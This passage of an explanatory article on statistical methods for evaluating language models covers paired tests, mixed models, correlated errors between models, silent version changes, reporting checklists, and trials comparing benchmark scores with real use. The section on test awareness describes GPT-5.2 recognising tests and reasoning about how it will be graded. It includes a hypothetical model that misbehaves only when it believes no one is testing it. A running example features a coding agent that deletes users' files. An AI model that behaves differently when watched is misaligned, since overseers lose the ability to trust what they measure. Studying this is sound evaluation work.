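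One of three common mistakes in calculating the wider margin is to treat all 1,000 answers in the example as independent. This gives 2.8 points, about half the correct figure for similar items.

Another is to turn down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, so that repeated answers agree. Miller warns that this changes the model's behaviour and may just move the variation from the answers to the items. If the items in the example were yes-or-no questions and the model always gave its most probable answer, it would be right on every item in the first half and wrong on the rest. Its score would fall to 50%, and its margin on similar items would be 9.8 points no matter how many times she ran it.

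The third is to ignore that some items belong together, such as several questions about one passage. Miller compared the ordinary standard error with one that treats each group as a unit. The grouped version was about three times as large on the reading test DROP and almost twice as large on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in many languages. If the analyst with the 200 transcripts drew her sessions independently at random, the 6 with deletions would suggest a rate between about 1% and 6% in similar sessions. But if the sessions came from 20 customers with ten each, and the correlation between two sessions of the same customer was 0.2, they would give only about as much information as 71 independent sessions, and the range would be wider.

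### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same questions, an analyst should compare them question by question. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 200 questions once.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 120 | 30 |
| **A wrong** | 14 | 36 |

A gets 150 right (75%) and B gets 134 right (67%). An unpaired test uses only these totals, as if the two models had answered different questions. Under this test, the standard error of the 8-point gap is 4.5 points and the p-value is about 0.08, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

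In the table, both models were right or both were wrong on 156 items, so these don't favour either model. Only one model was right on the other 44. If the models were equally good, we would expect those 44 to split roughly evenly, but they split 30 to 14. McNemar's test, which is a paired test, divides the difference of 16 by the square root of 44, giving 2.41 and a p-value of about 0.016. The exact p-value, which is the chance that 44 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, is 0.023. The paired 95% interval for A's lead is 1.6 to 14.4 points. Because each model answered each item only once, these figures already allow for luck in both the answers and the choice of items.

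The paired test requires results for each item, which older reports often don't give. When those results are missing, an analyst can use Wang's rule of thumb, drawn from comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the paired standard error is roughly the standard error of one model's own score. For model A that is 3.1 points, close to the actual paired standard error of 3.3. Wang checked the rule only on tests with right and wrong answers, so it may not hold for measures of harmful behaviour.

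Paired tests can detect smaller differences when each item is run several times. Wang's example is HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For two typical models that each solve about half of them, the smallest difference an unpaired test can detect is about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 if the results are also averaged over many runs.

More runs help so much here because two models often score low on the same items, and subtracting one model's scores from the other's cancels out that shared difficulty. Suppose the model with 70% on the 100-item panel has two rivals that each average 65%.

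| | Chance on the first 50 items | Chance on the other 50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Similar rival | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Dissimilar rival | 40% | 90% | 65% |

With 10 runs per item, the model leads each rival on this panel by 5 points, plus or minus 3.5, so both leads are significant. On similar items, the margin of error for the lead over the similar rival is still 3.5 points, because the gap is the same on every item. The margin grows to 10.4 points for the dissimilar rival, because a panel with slightly more items of the second kind could have reversed the order. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST points out in its results on GPQA-Diamond.

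Most pairs of language models seem closer to the first case. Wang found that the variation in their answers usually contributes more to the uncertainty of a comparison than the choice of items does. In one experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the gap between two models trained from the same starting point was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem, and 3.5 when Wang averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints.

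### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates these quantities together. It treats some influences on the result as *fixed*, which means that the analyst cares about those particular ones, such as the language models she is comparing. It treats others as *random*, which means that they are a sample from a larger population, such as the items. A simple version is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u

Here p is the chance that a given language model gets a given item right, a is the model's ability, and u is the item's easiness. The left side is the log-odds of p, a rescaling that keeps the predicted percentage between 0 and 100. For a model with a 70% chance on an item of average difficulty, a is 0.85. That model's chance falls to 24% on an item with a u of −2 and rises to about 95% on one with a u of +2. The software treats the values of u as following a bell curve and estimates its width. If the curve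 is wide, another set of items could have given quite a different score, and the confidence interval for generalized accuracy accounts for this.

Keller and colleagues found that mixed models often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did. They also found that the chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 AI models, and that the difficulty ratings assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but the word problems about simple tables varied more in difficulty, and the models answered each one more consistently, than the questions about whether arguments were valid.

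Mixed models can also handle data with several layers, such as questions within topics within benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the *HiBayES* framework for this kind of data, especially for small tests of agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. When AISI used it to compare two models, the differences were similar to those from ordinary t-tests. HiBayES helped more in cases that t-tests handle badly, such as benchmarks of very different sizes.

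However, mixed models need more assumptions. In the formula above, a hard item is hard for every model, so it would describe the dissimilar rival badly. An analyst with enough data can fix this by adding a term for each combination of model and item.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a fuller model of this kind, with terms for the scaffold, the software that gives a language model its tools and turns its output into actions. They fitted it to 22 agent benchmarks and drew their main results from nine of them. They defined reliability as the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

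This is Clark's fallacy again, applied to scaffolds instead of words. Each of the nine benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds, and some models did better in one than in another. Adding tasks doesn't help with that. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. The estimates are rather uncertain because there were so few scaffolds, but anyone who wants to compare models should try more scaffolds before writing more tasks.

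### What happened to the GSM-Symbolic result

Mixed models have weakened one well-known claim about language models. In GSM-Symbolic (2025), Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school maths questions from an older benchmark, GSM8K, and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 language models they tested consistently did worse on the variants than on the originals. The researchers saw this as evidence that the models could not really reason and had only learned to reproduce familiar problems.

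Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of those models again. The 5,000 variants come from only 100 questions, so they are not independent. Their mixed model therefore gave each question its own baseline difficulty and estimated how much being a variant changed the odds of a correct answer. They refitted it on 2,000 resamples, each made by drawing whole questions with all their variants. The change was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. That count is generous because it doesn't correct for having run 20 tests.

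Długosz and colleagues also noticed that the variants tended to have larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. When they added number size to the mixed model, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight language models. They then tried four rewordings of the worked examples in the prompt, and for five of the eight the change was not significant under any of them. For another, Phi-2, it disappeared only when the model wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic.

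The other 12 models may still have done slightly worse on the variants, because a test with only 100 underlying questions could easily miss a small drop. The new study also covers only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, none of them recent. But it does undermine the general claim, since an inability to reason is only one of several explanations for the drops, and many of the drops may be chance.

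### The assumption that no formula supplies

The GSM-Symbolic variants were meant to be similar items, but their larger numbers affected the scores. Every interval for similar items depends on the assumption that the tested items resemble a random sample of the target population. Miller acknowledges this and describes the population as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Benchmarks are rarely random samples, because people write the items, collect them from exams, or keep the ones that an older model got wrong.

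If the selection favours hard items, the interval will be too low. Suppose that in the target population, 80% of items are like the first half of the 100-item panel and 20% are like the second half. The model's true score there is 85%, well above its interval of 64.6% to 75.4%. As in the full-disk example, adding more items in the same mix doesn't help, since 10,000 of them would give 70% plus or minus 0.5 points. An analyst who knows the true mix can correct the score by giving the first kind of item a weight of 80%.

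Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that larger item pools and tighter confidence intervals don't show that a score carries over to other task formats or to actual use. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) welcomes the recent interest in confidence intervals but notes that the work so far mainly addresses uncertainty from the limited number of items.

The analyst should choose a population that fits how the items were collected. If she drew her 200 transcripts at random from all the sessions in March, she can apply her interval to all the March sessions. To say something about April too, she should at least check whether the April sessions have similar lengths, programming languages and kinds of task.

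### Rankings usually hold up better than scores

When the test items change, the ranking of several models often changes less than their scores do. The best-known early evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two popular benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

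The rivals in the 100-item example show why this happens and when it doesn't. Suppose a new panel has 30 items of the first kind and 70 of the second. The model's expected score falls from 70% to 60% and the similar rival's falls from 65% to 55%, so the model still leads that rival by 5 points. The dissimilar rival's expected score rises from 65% to 75%, which puts it ahead of both.

Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, compared 12 algorithms that make predictions from hospital records. They used two datasets, each with ten prediction tasks designed by experts and ten generated at random by a program, and ranked the algorithms by average performance on each of the four sets of tasks. Any two of these rankings put between 76% and 92% of the pairs of algorithms in the same order, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The same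 algorithm came first in all four rankings and the same three came last, while the order in the middle varied more.

An average ranking can still be wrong for a particular task. On expert-designed tasks, about 15% to 17% of single-task comparisons went against the average order in the same setting, compared with 8% to 11% on random tasks. A hospital that wants to predict one specific outcome should therefore test for that outcome.

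It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models. Pollet and McDermott trained the algorithms separately for each task, so they compared training methods, while a benchmark usually compares finished models. They had only two datasets, both from hospitals, and ten tasks per setting, and they didn't repeat the training with different random starting points. AI coding agents rebuilt all 12 algorithms from the published descriptions and code, and some of the new versions may not match the originals.

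Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores for language-model agents were much less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. This matters for safety because many safety claims are about a threshold. To show that an agent deletes files in fewer than 2% of sessions, an analyst needs a reliable rate, and knowing that the agent is safer than its competitors doesn't help.

Rankings are also least reliable between models with nearly equal scores, which is where people tend to pay the most attention to them. *evalci* (2026) uses the model-comparison software of the same name to reanalyse a public comparison of several models. After correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

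## Extending the result to other models and later versions

An analyst who wants to generalise to more items can try to draw them at random, but she can rarely do that with models. She tests the ones she can access and afford, then hopes that the result holds for other models and later versions.

### Why twelve models are seldom twelve draws

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), a study of how language models change their opinions, openly explains its choice of models. It mainly used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which could efficiently handle the very large number of queries the simulations needed. It repeated part of the experiment on GPT-4o-mini because Google and OpenAI led the market at the time. These are sensible reasons, but the two models are not a sample of language models in general.

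The wider literature also concentrates on a few model families. Gringras and Salahshoor audited published papers and found that four families (OpenAI's GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama) supplied the main model in 86.7% of the papers whose main model they could identify. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, released in 2024.

Models also resemble each other because their developers train them on much of the same text, with similar methods, and sometimes on the output of other models. Statistical software doesn't automatically account for this. For example, *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in 63 languages. Its mixed model treats the seven as independent draws from a bell curve, although six of them come in pairs, each pair from one developer. This assumption matters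 little for the paper's main findings, which are about languages, but it would matter to anyone who used the same formula to predict an eighth model's score.

Suppose an analyst tests twelve models, three from each of four companies, and all twelve show some behaviour. If the models were independent random draws, the method that gives an upper bound after a clean record would give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/12), or 78%, on the share of such models that show the behaviour. But if models from the same company always behave alike, she has only four independent observations. The lower bound is then 0.05^(1/4), or 47%, so she can't claim that most such models show the behaviour.

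### How far models' errors overlap

Counting families assumes that different companies' models are independent, and they don't seem to be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

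The individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and often on the same ones. All nine were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51, while independent errors would almost never produce a pair that all nine got wrong. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into an effective number of independent models with a standard formula from survey statistics:

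effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is their average correlation. For nine models and r = 0.391, the result is 2.18, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Adding more models like these would help very little, since the result cannot exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

Some pairs are harder than others, which would make errors coincide even if the models were unrelated. To test how much this mattered, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so this kind of difficulty explains only a small part of the overlap. Two other datasets gave effective numbers of 2.35 and 2.48. The intervals reflect only uncertainty from the choice of items, so they don't extend to other tasks or other sets of models.

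Other studies have found a lot of overlap. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

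Kim and colleagues also measured how much of this agreement comes from models sharing a developer or basic architecture. A shared developer raised the agreement rate by only about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8, so most of the agreement was between apparently unrelated models. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Relationships between models can also be hard to detect. On a second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking the two.

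Two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this when they tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. They compared each pair's agreement with the level expected from the two models' error rates and from how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar. They based their measure of similarity on how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by the two models' texts. Because the 703 pairs come from only 38 models, they resampled whole models to calculate the uncertainty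 on each benchmark.

If models shared behaviours as much as Kohli's models shared errors, the twelve models in the example would count as about 2.3 independent models, and the lower bound would fall to roughly 27%. That figure is only an illustration, because models could make the same mistakes on the same questions and still differ in whether they delete files. The analyst can't estimate the right correlation from the twelve results either, because every model showed the behaviour and so the results don't vary. The analyst can safely report that all twelve models showed the behaviour, and name them.

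### From particular models to "AI"

Many papers make claims about models they did not test. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of pitfalls in research on language models and computer security, objects to studies that test small open models and draw conclusions about large commercial ones. Attacks and defences often depend on how a particular model behaves, so a defence that works on the small model may fail on the large one.

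Gringras and Salahshoor estimated how common such generalisations are in *Frontier Lag*. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". A paper qualified if it tested at least one named model on an applied task, in a field such as medicine, law or education, and reported a numerical result. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to select qualifying papers from their titles and abstracts, and to classify whether each abstract drew its conclusion about the tested models or about AI as a class. In the two subject areas they checked, the search had found about 60% of the relevant papers.

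They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts generalise to AI as a class, with a 95% interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. DeepSeek flagged about 42%. Compared with labels that two people had agreed on for a sample of papers, it had flagged about three quarters of the class-level abstracts and about 5% of the rest. A simple correction for these errors gives (0.42 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05), or 53%, close to the result of their more elaborate method. The interval doesn't cover every source of error, though. Using only one coder's labels as the standard gives 50.2%, and using only the other's gives 58.6%, which is outside the interval. Class-level claims also seem to be getting more common, with the odds rising by about 23% per year of publication.

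Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they didn't check whether any abstract was wrong and don't know whether a newer model would have changed any paper's result. They also don't know why researchers chose older models or wrote about "AI" in general, and they don't accuse anyone of bad faith. They count a general claim based on many leading models the same as one based on a single weak model. The 52.5% is the share of abstracts that make a general claim, and some of those claims may be well supported.

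### What changes between the test and the reader

Even a claim about one named model can go out of date, because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. In the prime-number case, two versions of GPT-4 had opposite default answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes with hourly requests to 189 services from 10 providers over more than four months. It compared the probabilities each service gave for a single token, which is much cheaper than running a benchmark. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services, including some that hosted open models. The providers hadn't confirmed any of these changes, and a shift in probabilities may not alter the behaviour a researcher cares about.

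Sometimes the change seems drastic. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt to their evaluator. Its main measure of the evaluator's influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs of the same experiment in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. That is plausible, but a software fault could also produce exact zeros, and this is a single case. If the explanation is right, a model can change even when its name includes a fixed date.

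*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that such changes also weaken accountability, because the model a company describes in its compliance documents may not be the one its customers get.

Providers also retire models altogether. Sarkar found that four of eight had gone within ten weeks. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) replicates an earlier study of how well language models find security flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). That study used three GPT versions that OpenAI planned to shut down in 2026. The replication first repeats the study with the same prompt, data and method, then tests whether the main findings hold for other model families. This order is useful because a failure in the first stage points to a problem with the original result or its description, while a failure only in the second suggests that the result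 was specific to GPT.

When a model is no longer available, researchers have to substitute another, and how much this changes the results depends on the model's role. *CARE-MH* (2026) repeated several mental health benchmarks with replacements for retired models. Most results stayed within 0.05 of the originals, even with newer judge models, but replacing the models under test caused large changes.

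New settings and tools can make a result outdated even if the model hasn't changed. A model that failed a task in a plain chat may pass it with a reasoning mode, web search or a better scaffold. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, the evaluation organisation METR found that on some agent tasks, how testers prompted and equipped a model mattered much more than which version they tested.

### What to record

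A report should contain enough detail for readers to tell how old the result is and to rerun the test. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, and the table below combines its most relevant items with recommendations from *Chasing Shadows* and Michaelov and colleagues.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The provider's exact identifier for the model | "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4" can mean many versions |
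| For an open model, the commit (the exact revision of its files), the download date and source, and any quantization (storing its numbers less precisely to save memory) | Compressed or updated copies can behave differently |
| The provider, and whether access was through an app or an API | An app may add hidden instructions, filters or memories of past chats |
| The first and last dates of testing | Readers can check which updates came later |
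| Reasoning mode and effort | The same model can score very differently with reasoning on |
| Tools, search and scaffold | These can matter more than the model version |
| Full prompts, sampling settings and runs per item | Small changes can alter the result |
| Hardware and software versions, if known | These also affect the output |

The checklist's designers give two different lists of essential items. In their paper, they want journals to reject any submission that omits the model version, the kind of capability it claims to measure or, where relevant, the reasoning mode. Their separate specification instead requires the version and the test date, which is clearly needed to date a result.

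Few papers come close to this standard. Among full texts that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Of the 3,052 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could work out which settings applied, only 36 reported all of them.

Even with a full record, researchers may be unable to repeat the test on a closed model. But Michaelov and colleagues think readers can at least use the approximate version and date to judge when they should definitely not assume the same behaviour. Researchers can store a copy of an open model and rerun it later.

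An analyst who depends on a closed model can also run the same few items at the start and end of her study, and again before publication. If the results change, the service may have changed. She needs some fresh items as well, in case the fixed ones leak into training data. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) notes that old models are available only as providers serve them now, so testing one today doesn't necessarily show how it behaved at release.

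### When a finding carries over to later models

By default, a result applies to the versions tested, on the dates of the test. The two good reasons to extend it to later models are a trend that has already predicted new models correctly and a known cause that is still present in the later models.

A trend that merely fits past models is weak evidence. Suppose four successive versions of the coding agent deleted files in 6%, 4.5%, 3.4% and 2.5% of sessions, a drop of about a quarter each time. The analyst could register a prediction of 1.9% for the fifth version before its release, much as Thomas and colleagues registered their procedure for the next model. But on 200 tasks, a true rate of 1.9% would usually produce 1 to 8 deletions. If the new version were no better than the last, she would expect about 5, so a result in that range would hardly distinguish continued improvement from none.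 She would need far more tasks, or several correct predictions in a row.

Behaviour can also reverse between versions. Across 44 models, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* found one behaviour that nearly all models shared and another that changed direction within every model lineage. These changes show that it is risky to assume a new version will behave like the old one. They don't establish a general law of how models develop, because they might come from size or training methods rather than release date.

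Some patterns look more durable. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that largely the same languages were easy or hard for all seven of their models. The median agreement between the models' rankings across benchmarks was about 0.75, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Features of the languages, such as their script and how much text is available, explained 79% of the variation between languages on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks. Someone could use these features to predict how the languages will rank for a new model before testing it. Until such a prediction succeeds, the pattern is promising but has been shown only in seven models.

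Their strongest predictor also suggests a possible mechanism. Models did better in languages that they represented internally in much the same way as English. Anyone with access to a new open model could measure this similarity and predict which languages the model will do worse in. This is still a correlation. To show that the similarity causes better scores, researchers would have to change it and see whether the scores changed too.

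With an agent, the cause may be easier to test. Suppose the analyst finds that the coding agent deletes files because of an instruction in its scaffold to free up space when the disk is nearly full, and that the deletions stop when she removes the instruction. If the next version uses the same scaffold, she has good reason to expect the same problem. She should still run the new version on some of the tasks with and without the instruction, since a better model might request confirmation before deleting files.

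Rerunning the original test is often the most direct way to check whether a result extends to other models. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) found invented scenes in an autobiography that an AI system wrote in 2025, then gave two 2026 models the same documented inputs for a sample of 60 days. Both models produced text that failed the fact check on every sampled day, much like the original. The comparison is imperfect because the first memoir came from ten days of guided conversation and the new versions from single requests, and different raters judged some of the texts. It still shows that the two later models had the same problem, which the 2025 result alone could not have shown.

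## Comparing panel results with behaviour in real use

Even if an analyst tests the right version of a model on a representative sample of tasks, the model may perform differently once people start using it. A few studies have measured this difference, either in trials with human participants or by checking forecasts against records of actual use.

### What a fixed panel leaves out

Test items usually include everything the model needs to answer, but users often leave some of it out because they don't know which details matter. In Ling's experiment with medical cases, GPT-5.5 did much worse when it had to ask for findings than when it was given the most useful ones. A real patient would probably be harder to question than a complete case record.

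Test items can also give a model help it won't get in real use. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 multiple-choice medical questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, when guessing would give about 20%. Its score without images fell to 20% when the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones, so it had probably been using familiar combinations of questions and options. Patients don't give a model five diagnoses to choose from. But the images raised GPT-5's score by almost 29 points, and no patients took part, so the experiment can't show how useful the model would be in a clinic.

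In real use, a model can also try again after a user corrects a mistake or a reviewer asks for changes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes how human reviewers judged solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the reviewers' decisions.

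This shows that a benchmark score of 60% doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of real problems to the maintainers' satisfaction. The benchmark result itself stands, because the code did pass the tests. METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because the agents had no chance to revise their work as a human programmer would. Leaving out feedback can therefore make a model look worse than it would be in use, as well as better.

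Panels also rarely match how often each situation comes up in real use. Suppose a coding agent deletes files in 30% of sessions on a panel designed to provoke deletions, and 1 in 1,000 real sessions is like those on the panel. At the same deletion rate, these sessions would add deletions in 0.03% of all real sessions. If the agent also deletes files in 0.1% of ordinary sessions, more than three quarters of the sessions with deletions will be of a kind the panel doesn't represent.

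OpenAI has published figures for ChatGPT showing that panel results can differ from behaviour in real use. Williams and colleagues compare GPT-5.4's failure rates in use with its results on a panel of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The model failed on 21.0% of the panel's harassment prompts and 16.9% of its violence prompts, but in use harassment was more than four times as common as violence, at 63.4 against 13.7 replies per 100,000. It had no failures on the panel's prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but in use it produced 11.4 failing replies per 100,000 in that category. Such a panel can show how a model responds to difficult prompts, but its percentages don't predict how often the model will fail in use.

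### Models that can tell they are being tested

If a model recognises a test, it may behave better than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade its work.

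| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy called the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning stated that this was a test (alignment tests only) | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning included metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The ranges cover different groups of tests, including SWE-bench, mathematics questions and scenarios meant to reveal scheming. The top row shows what GPT-5.2 can detect when asked directly, which doesn't prove that it usually notices unprompted. The other two rows come closer to measuring that, but they miss anything the model doesn't write down. The copy seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with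 schoolwork.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognised tests as well as the copy of GPT-5.2 did, it would misbehave in at most about 0.02% of test items but in 1.9% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues found signs in the model's reasoning that awareness of being tested sometimes affected its decisions in alignment tests, but they didn't measure how much it changed the rate of misbehaviour. They also measured awareness only in GPT-5.2, so newer models could be more or less aware.

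### Novices in a biology laboratory

By mid-2025, leading language models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning experiments and solving laboratory problems. This raised the concern that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used a preregistered randomised trial to test how much the models actually help novices.

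The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, chosen for their benchmark scores. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

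The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was imprecise because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models don't help.

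Other results suggest that language models help a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that language models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is exploratory. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these are not 22 independent results, because people who get stuck early in a procedure are missing from all the later steps as well.

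The trial is evidence against the inference that a model with those benchmark scores will greatly help a novice, though it doesn't show that the scores were wrong. The benchmarks compare a model with experts, while the trial compares novices who have a model with novices who can search the web. A model could beat the experts and still add little to what novices can find online. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

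Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer, whereas experts write the benchmark questions in technical language. This is probably only part of the explanation. In the DNA task, the models themselves often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models more also did no better at growing cells.

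The results apply to one laboratory, to participants with four hours of training in using language models, and to models from summer 2025. Hong and colleagues say their estimate may not be a suitable worst case, because later models and specialised tools could help more.

### Experienced programmers with and without AI

METR ran a similar comparison with experts. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI tools were allowed for each one. Most of the AI use involved the code editor Cursor and two versions of Claude, 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

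On average, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Almost nobody had expected this.

| Source | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecasts by economists | −39% |
| Forecasts by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| The programmers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| The programmers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The trial's result is compatible with high benchmark scores. METR had early evidence that agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution in some of these projects, but left out documentation, tests or other requirements. An expert who knows the code well may spend more time explaining the task and correcting the output than the model saves. The trial is therefore evidence against inferring time savings from benchmark scores, but only for people and projects like these. Becker and colleagues think the tools could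 well save time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, which implies a p-value of about 0.03. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a much stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, and recommends describing results as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of significant or not. By that standard, the slowdown is probably only suggestive. In a post about communicating its results, METR (2025) considered it a much more robust conclusion that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. The table supports this, since the programmers' own estimate after the study differs from the measured effect by 39 percentage points.

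METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Its update on that trial (METR, 2026) covers 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 programmers who had also been in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new programmers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

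These figures probably understate the benefit because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were increasingly missing from the trial. More programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

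Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If she withholds two of those four from the trial, it will measure a saving of 12.5%. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because she withholds the tasks before the researchers assign the conditions.

METR believes that programmers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. It can't tell how much of the difference between the trials comes from better tools. One new design it is considering would give every programmer fixed tasks, with or without AI. This would be a fixed panel with users in it. Programmers could no longer hold back tasks, but the work would be less like their normal jobs.

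### Replaying logged conversations

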